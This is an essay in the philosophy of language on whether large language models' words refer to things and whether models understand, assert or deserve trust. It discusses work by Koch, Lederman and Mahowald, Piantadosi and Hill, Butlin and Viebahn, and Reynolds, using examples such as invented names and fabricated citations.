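Even when both conditions are met, Coelho Mollo and Millière decline to say that LLMs understand language or anything else. They think that having internal states about the world may be a crucial step towards understanding but is probably not enough for it. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what grounding gets us if it isn't evidence of understanding. One answer is that it makes error possible, since an internal state that is about nothing can't misrepresent anything, just as a name that refers to nobody can't be used to say something false about Obama.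 The possibility of error is worth having, but it doesn't require understanding, since a road sign can also be wrong.

### Models that can see the coconut

The claim that models can't identify what they talk about is out of date. In the reply to Green, Koch grants that current LLMs have "no perceptual capacities". That is true by definition if an LLM takes in only text, but it was already false of the leading chatbots. Coelho Mollo and Millière had listed GPT-4 among the models trained on images as early as 2023. Such a model can identify the coconut in a photograph of a row of objects, which is the task the octopus was supposed to fail.

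Coelho Mollo and Millière also describe systems that act. These "vision language action" models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, are trained on images, language, and records of a robot's movements and the state of its body. Coelho Mollo and Millière had argued that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for internal states to be about the world. A model that receives pixels may learn only patterns among pixels, and putting a language model on top of a robot with a separate controller doesn't change what the language model's states are about. The newer systems are better candidates for having states about the world, because training selects some of their internal states for helping the robot act successfully.

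None of this damages Koch's argument, which never required a speaker to recognise anything. It might even extend the argument a little. Koch said that an LLM couldn't name a thing by pointing at it. A robot that labels an object in view comes close to doing so, though someone would still have to explain what replaces the intention to name it. The change matters more for the sceptics, who can no longer support the general claim that "language models understand nothing" by saying that the models lack perception. They may also have to specify which system, or which part of it, they mean. Many current systems combine one or more models with search, stored memory and software that runs code, and Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether it is the base model, some component, or the whole system working over time that has contents.

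### Names that nobody had used before

A photocopier can pass on inherited reference, so inherited reference is no evidence of a mind. Lederman and Mahowald look at names a model could not have inherited. They asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, to pick a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, though nobody had called him that before. In their second case, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and describes the picture using those names. The parts did not exist until the model drew them, so the model can't have inherited their names from its training text.

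Lederman and Mahowald consider whether some human being's intentions could supply the reference instead:

- The people who gave feedback in training might supply it, but models that never had such feedback seem able to coin names too.
- The developers might, as the maker of a thermometer gives meaning to readings nobody has thought of. But one team could build a model as a chatbot and another could build the same model just to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if only the chatbot's new names referred.
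- The user who wrote the prompt might, except that the prompt could have come from a random generator.
- The reader might, and they think this is the most promising suggestion. But suppose a frog evolved to croak something that sounds like "rain" only on nights before rain. An English speaker could learn about the weather from it, and the croak still wouldn't be an English word.

On Kripke's theory, the standard one, a person who introduces a name must intend to refer to something with it. If the model's new names refer, and no human supplies the intention, the simplest explanation is that the model supplies it. Lederman and Mahowald therefore count these names as some evidence that LLMs have beliefs, desires and intentions.

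Lederman and Mahowald connect this with interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation in this sense predicts accurately, covers a wide range of circumstances and is easy to use. "The apple wants to fall" is a poor explanation because we have no independent way to tell when the apple will want to fall. But suppose a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history and asks what Lu is like. The model answers that Lu teaches, holds office hours and reads French. We could in principle predict this answer from the model's billions of numerical parameters, but it is far easier to suppose that the model believes Lu is a history professor. Interpretationists would stop attributing that belief if the model kept contradicting itself about Lu. They don't require consciousness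 for belief, and Lederman and Mahowald doubt that LLMs are conscious.

The evidence from new names depends on the premise that coining a name takes an intention. Koch has already given up the matching premise for borrowed names, so he could give up this one too. Perhaps the description in the surrounding text fixes who "Marion Starlight" is, without anyone's intention. He hasn't worked this out, and until someone does, coined names give us a real reason to doubt the assumption that models have no mental states. Lederman and Mahowald are also somewhat sympathetic to denying that such names refer at all, which avoids the problem but treats a passage that everyone can follow as partly meaningless. The names add rather little for a convinced interpretationist, because the case for beliefs rests on the model's behaviour as a whole. Tool use probably adds more, because if an agent tries a second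 website after the first one fails, saying that it wants to book the flight helps us predict what it will do next.

### Stamps, bridges and Paris

The remaining claim is that models grasp no relations between concepts, and the evidence on this has little to do with chains of users. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that a word's meaning depends mainly on its conceptual role, which is how the concept connects to other concepts. A postage stamp could be made of glass, be larger than a house, or exist only online. Nobody has considered all the things that might count as stamps, so knowing the word can't consist of knowing a list of them. We know roughly that you pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter. "Justice" also has a meaning, though it has no obvious referent, and so does "perpetual motion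 machine", though no such machine can exist.

Piantadosi and Hill conclude that Bender and Koller assumed, without showing, that reference is the key to meaning. The octopus lacks part of the conceptual role of "coconut", such as what a coconut looks like, but has other parts. Piantadosi and Hill's main evidence that LLMs have conceptual roles is how the models' internal states are arranged. In one study they cite, a model trained on text alone recovered much of the geometry of colour space, meaning which colours are close to which. In another, a few examples connecting words to real colours were enough to align the model's arrangement with the real one, which suggests that the relations were already in place.

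Koch can work out what a model's words refer to from where its text came from and what training was for. Piantadosi and Hill think that nobody can tell which meanings a system has from its training data or architecture, because meanings depend on how the system's internal states relate to one another. Both views could be right, because what a word refers to can vary independently of its conceptual role. The two speakers in the Twin Earth example have the same conceptual role for "water" but refer to different liquids, while Martha and Obama's biographer refer to the same man with hardly any conceptual role in common.

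But a model might contain an arrangement of states without using it. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, address this with work that intervenes on a model's internal states. They take understanding to consist in grasping connections, and distinguish three levels. A model has conceptual understanding if one internal representation unites the many ways a thing can appear. It has understanding of the state of the world if it connects such representations into facts, and principled understanding if it finds a rule that connects many facts.

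The main example of the conceptual level is a direction in the internal space of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. It became active when the text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and under descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", and also when the model received pictures of the bridge. It was most active only when the bridge was the topic, so it wasn't just a detector of bridges or famous landmarks. Researchers then raised its activation to ten times the normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form. The model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge, although it would usually say that it had no physical form. The representation therefore affects what the model says.

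Beckmann and Queloz point to "grokking" as evidence of principled understanding. In grokking, a model that has apparently only memorised its training examples suddenly begins to get new cases right after further training. This change usually makes the model's internal workings simpler, as if it had replaced a long list of answers with a rule.

This is better evidence about understanding than anything in the theory of reference, at least for someone who agrees that understanding consists in making connections. It won't persuade someone who thinks that understanding also takes consciousness, or caring about the answer. Beckmann and Queloz don't claim that models understand as people do. The same model may use a compact rule for one task and a shallow shortcut for the next. It can therefore understand one thing and not another, so saying that it "understands nothing" is too blunt to be very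 useful.

The physicist Joo Yull Rhee wants to bring some of this structure into reference itself. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* accepts that Koch's chains keep a word connected to its referent, but objects that they don't explain how a model uses the word properly in context. "Paris" calls for different continuations in a sentence about capitals, about the Louvre or about Texas. Rhee proposes that reference is a "referential profile", an organised set of ways to describe a thing, tell it from others, draw inferences about it and correct mistakes. People build profiles through perception, memory and feeling, while a model can have only a derivative profile, drawn from traces of human practice in text and stored as numerical relations. Rhee treats features like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge as indirect evidence of such profiles, but denies that having a derivative profile amounts to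 understanding.

If Rhee is right, reference is more informative about understanding than Koch claims, because a system with a good profile of Paris can already do much of what Beckmann and Queloz call understanding. But Martha is a problem for this proposal, because her profile of Obama contains one false item and she still refers to him. Rhee could answer that the community has the profile and Martha only draws on it, but that is close to Koch's own view. It seems clearer to say that the chain determines what a word refers to, and to treat the profile as a measure of how much the user knows about the referent.

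An imaginary case from mathematics shows how little the two questions depend on each other. Suppose a language model proved a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to settle for decades, and a proof checker, a program that tests whether each step follows from earlier ones, accepted the proof.

Nobody had to decide what the model's words referred to before accepting the result. Lean checks whether each step follows from earlier ones, and would accept the same steps whatever the symbols stood for. The system can't have copied the proof from its training text, since the problem was open. That rules out the crudest deflationary picture, which Beckmann and Queloz trace to Ned Block's imaginary machine that looks up every answer in an enormous table. The proof is strong evidence that something in the system was sensitive to how the concepts were related, and that evidence would be just as strong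 if Koch were wrong about reference. It doesn't show that the system had beliefs or was conscious, or which internal mechanism produced the proof.

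## Does reference make a model's output an assertion, or a reason to trust it?

Koch ends the 2025 article by asking whether we are right to take language models' output "at face value". That could mean giving the words their usual meanings, or also believing what the model writes. Koch defends only the first, and only for names and paradigm terms. He argues that reference lets sentences be true or false, but he gives no account of assertion, testimony or trust. In the reply to Green, he allows that models may be unable to perform some illocutionary acts, but denies that this stops their words from referring.

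### A false sentence and an invented author

Suppose a user asks where Obama was born and the model answers, "Barack Obama was born in Kenya." It follows from Koch's view that the sentence is false, because the name refers to a man who was born in Honolulu. The same chain of earlier uses would link the name to him if the model had answered correctly, so reference makes error possible but doesn't make the answer any more likely to be true. Conspiracy theorists who write about Obama's birth use his name to refer to him just as biographers do, and a model can borrow the name from either.

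If the user instead asks for a short story in which Obama is born in Kenya, the model may produce exactly the same sentence, with the same reference. The sentence will be just as false, but this time the model has done what the user wanted. Williams and Bayne (2024) point out in *Chatting with Bots* that researchers who worry about "hallucinations" mean falsehoods presented as facts, and worry less about false sentences in a story. Reference can't be what distinguishes the answer from the story, because it is the same in both.

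An invented citation goes wrong differently. Suppose a model supports a claim about sleep with a 2019 article by "Ellen Varga" that doesn't exist. The model has made up a name that looks right for the field. On Koch's view the name, like "Buguhajorishka", has no chain behind it, so it probably refers to no one, even if a real Ellen Varga studies sleep. The model also couldn't have introduced the name by description, because "the author of this article" fits nobody.

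But if the real Varga has published on sleep and her papers are in the training text, the model may have taken her name from them and attached it to an article she never wrote. The name then plausibly refers to her, and the claim that she wrote the article is false. A reader can't tell from the citation whether this has happened, because that depends on where the model got the name. Finding out that Varga exists won't help much either, so the reader has to look for the article.

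*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds 2026) explains why models might make this kind of mistake. Training on text should preserve patterns that many documents share better than it preserves particular records. A model could then do well on a well-documented subject and still make up the quotations, identifiers and author lists needed to check its output. Reynolds expects a search tool to help especially with these errors, because it supplies the missing records. Reynolds proposes experiments to test these predictions but does not report error rates.

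### What asserting takes

To assert something is to put it forward as true. A person can say a meaningful sentence without asserting it. In an example from Williams and Bayne, someone says "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone. The sentence is true and the name refers to the city, but the person hasn't asserted anything.

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) require that an asserter's outputs have the function of describing how things are, and that those it interacts with be able to sanction it. They think a model with only pre-training fails the first requirement, because the function of its outputs may be only to be statistically likely. Fine-tuning for correctness may give its outputs a descriptive function. On Koch's account, a model's words already refer after pre-training. If both accounts are right, a model can produce a false sentence about Obama before its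 outputs have the function of describing how things are.

Butlin and Viebahn argue that even fine-tuned models fail the second requirement. As Williams and Bayne explain it, a speaker can be sanctioned only if others keep track of its credibility, it is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for it. People can keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and training on human feedback may make it sensitive to their judgments. But a thermometer might be sensitive in the same way if it had a button for reporting bad readings and recalibrated itself after enough presses, and it still wouldn't assert anything. Butlin and Viebahn think the thermometer lacks interests, which would probably require being conscious or caring about something, and they see little reason to credit current models with either.

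The thermometer lacks something that assertion requires, but that may not be interests. It also can't defend a reading, explain it, or withdraw it when someone offers a better one. Advanced chatbots do all of this, though imperfectly, which Williams and Bayne count as a reason to take chatbot assertion seriously. A dying witness with nothing left to lose can still assert that a certain man attacked her. Butlin and Viebahn could reply that losing credibility would still be bad for her, but they would need an account of interests to explain why, and they don't offer one.

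Koch can accept all of this, whichever side is right about interests, because neither requirement applies to reference. For the same reason, Koch can accept most of the argument made by Gubelmann, whom he cites as a sceptic about whether language models perform speech acts. Gubelmann argues that to speak is to act, and that acting means pursuing a goal. On this view, an organism functions to maintain itself, whereas a language model is an artefact with no goals of its own. Gubelmann imagines a tortoise that, by coincidence, scratches into the sand the solution to a problem facing someone on the beach. The tortoise hasn't told that person what to do, and according to Gubelmann, neither has ChatGPT when it produces good advice.

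Koch would have to reject part of this comparison between ChatGPT's advice and the tortoise's scratches, because the scratches, like the output of the random letter generator, contain no words, whereas the advice contains words that refer. But he could agree that nobody gave the advice. He could also stay neutral on Tiehen's argument, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, that models can't learn causal relations and therefore can't represent other minds, as speech acts require. Tiehen's premise about causal relations looks doubtful now that coding agents routinely change a program, run it and use the result to decide what to change next.

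Koch's comparison with people gives only limited support here. He says that someone who couldn't apologise or warn could still refer to people by name. This is convincing partly because we imagine her doing other things with names, such as asking where Obama lives. If Gubelmann is right, a model, unlike any ordinary speaker, can't perform any of these acts. Koch does better to rely on the difference between words and speakers, since a name printed on a badge also refers.

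Koch has to deny Mallory's fictionalism. As Koch describes it, Mallory holds that LLMs don't really produce meaningful texts, and that treating the texts as meaningful is a useful fiction. If Koch is right that design can take the place of an intention, then "Obama" in an LLM's output really does refer to Obama, and we don't need to pretend that it does.

A more modest fictionalism is compatible with Koch's view. The user might pretend that somebody is telling her where Obama was born, while the words she reads are really about him. Audiences do something similar at a play about Julius Caesar. Reynolds discusses a related proposal by Ruyant, who treats chatbot outputs as props in a game of make-believe but grants that they become emails or scientific prose when people adopt them as their own. A person has then sent the words, even though the wording can stay the same.

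### Who answers for the output?

If a model can't be responsible for its output, perhaps someone else can. Williams and Bayne trace this idea to Nickel, who compares machine speech to a case in which a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She does the talking, but the request is his. But a chatbot's user often can't identify anyone in the father's position. If a chatbot tells a user that Obama was born in Kenya, for example, no one at the company that built the model decided to tell the user that.

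It is easier to identify who is responsible when a business puts a chatbot on its own website. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, held a medical practice liable for its chatbot's misrepresentations. The court rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party, and DLA Piper notes that a 2024 Canadian decision reached the same conclusion. Live Science's *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* reports that a Munich court has also ruled, subject to appeal, that Google can be liable for false claims in its AI summaries.

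These rulings give someone a reason to prevent false outputs, but they don't show that the doctors or Google asserted them. A manufacturer might have to pay for damage caused by a faulty thermometer without having made any claim about the temperature. The rulings don't depend on Koch's being right either, though his view makes it easy to say that the problem with the outputs was that they were false.

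Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that treating chatbots as proxies leaves a gap in responsibility, and that responsibility seems to belong to the chatbot itself. Löhr concludes that either chatbots don't speak or we need to broaden our notion of responsibility. Koch can accept that they don't speak, provided this means only that they perform no speech acts. The other option would need an account of what it means to hold a chatbot responsible, and if Butlin and Viebahn are right that a chatbot has no interests, blaming it would not matter to it.

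Models already commonly show a weaker kind of answerability. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, distinguishes responding to norms from owning them. When a user challenges a false statement, a model can withdraw it and produce a better one, and Leighton thinks this is enough for it to take part in linguistic practice. But the model doesn't treat the statement as a commitment that others can hold it to account for. For example, when a model corrects itself and then apologizes, the correction may be good even if the apology is empty. Apologies express remorse and take responsibility, and Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, in *Chatbot apologies*, doubt that chatbots are the kind of agent that can do this.

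Alternatively, one could change the notion of assertion, which theorists define by its norms, effects, causes or accompanying commitments. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), Cappelen and Dever suggest removing the features specific to humans, as they do with reference. Williams and Bayne are sceptical, since someone would have to develop the revised theory and show that it was better than the existing ones. They prefer to call chatbots proto-asserters, a borderline case they base on how the capacity to assert develops. Koch's argument gives no reason to choose between these proposals.

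### Relying on an instrument

Trust depends less on assertion than it may seem. We should rely on a thermometer rather than a liar, even though only the liar makes assertions. When a friend tells us that the train leaves at six, we take her word for it, and we can reproach her if she was careless. We have no such relationship with a thermometer. We need only evidence that its readings follow the temperature, and when they stop doing so we repair or replace it.

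In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that people can still learn from chatbots because readers supply the meaning. Suppose Sita finds an ant's trail in the sand that looks like the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window". She will naturally read "bat" as the animal or the sports equipment, depending on which comes to mind, though she would agree that the trail itself means nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the meaning she pretends the trail has "ersatz" meaning. In the same way, a user who asks whether any mammals can fly, and gets an answer about bats, will take "bat" to denote the animal. That reading is relevant to the question and more likely to teach the user something.

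Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that users can gain knowledge like this, but not by testimony, since nobody has asserted anything. They leave open what justifies the resulting beliefs. This is a large omission, because a sensible reading can still be false. Sita may read the ant's trail sensibly, but the trail gives her no reason to look for a bat in the window. A chatbot's answer is better evidence than the trail only if such answers tend to be true when people read them in the natural way. Pretending that someone wrote the answers can't explain why they would tend to be true.

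Koch can explain the reading without pretence, at least where something settles which sense of "bat" applies. But he doesn't explain reliability either. If one user is persuaded by Koch and another by Hattiangadi and Schoubye, the first will think the sentence about Obama and Kenya is false, and the second will think it is meaningless but would be false on the natural reading. Before they check, both have the same evidence about whether to believe it.

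A chatbot is also an unusual instrument because it gives readings on almost everything. A thermometer's accuracy in one room is some evidence that it will be accurate in the next, but a model's accuracy about European capitals is poor evidence that its citations will be accurate. Reynolds gives the example of a system that answers medical questions well by retrieving guidelines. Its success with those questions doesn't show that it will do well when the answer depends on measuring something in a particular patient.

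### How errors get corrected

Reynolds accepts, for the sake of argument, that models' words refer and asks what else it takes for outputs to track the truth. A laboratory might produce the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" with a calibrated instrument, keeping logs and running checks that would expose a mistake. A model working only from text might produce the same sentence because such numbers are common in reports of this kind. In both cases the sentence means the same thing and might be true, but if the amount of lead had been different, probably only the laboratory's sentence would have changed.

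Text-trained models have some connection to the facts, because people have checked claims about Obama's birthplace against records and corrected one another in writing. If the effects of those corrections survive training, the model's answer has what Reynolds calls derivative answerability. Such answerability requires more than Koch's chains of borrowed reference do. Propaganda can also leave lasting traces in a model, and a name borrowed from propaganda refers just as well as one borrowed from a careful biography.

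Old corrections can't help with a new error, however. For that, a system needs corrective control, which is the ability to detect and repair fresh mistakes. Reynolds applies this to the whole arrangement of model, tools, records and human reviewers, and gives five conditions. For the invented Varga article, they would come out roughly like this:

1. Information about which articles exist must reach the system, for example through a library catalogue.
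2. The system must be able to register that the article isn't there.
3. The check must not simply repeat the original mistake, as it might if the model asked a copy of itself whether the article existed.
4. The result must be specific enough to show which citation is wrong.
5. The system must be able to remove or replace the citation in time.

All five have to work together. A catalogue search is useless if the system doesn't use the result, and without a search, even a very fluent model has no result to use.

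Post-training doesn't automatically supply these conditions. Human raters may reward flattery instead of truth. Training against a proof checker or software tests is better in this respect, but the checking stops when training does. Corrections in conversation can also be short-lived. If a user points out that Obama was born in Honolulu, the model may get it right for the rest of the chat and then make the same mistake with someone else, unless the system stores the correction and uses it later.

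None of the five conditions requires the system to care about the truth. Reynolds contrasts this with Hicks and colleagues' charge that ChatGPT's outputs are bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning produced with indifference to truth. Reynolds thinks the problem is that the facts can't affect the output, and that caring about the truth wouldn't change this. It could therefore be reasonable to rely heavily on a system with no interests for subjects where its checks work, even if Butlin and Viebahn are right that it never asserts anything.

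The user can provide the check as well. Someone who looks for Varga's article, fails to find it and deletes the citation has checked that one claim herself. Koch's conclusion helps her somewhat, because she has to know what a sentence is about before she can check it. If "Obama" in the output stood for something other than the man, his birth record would be the wrong place to look.
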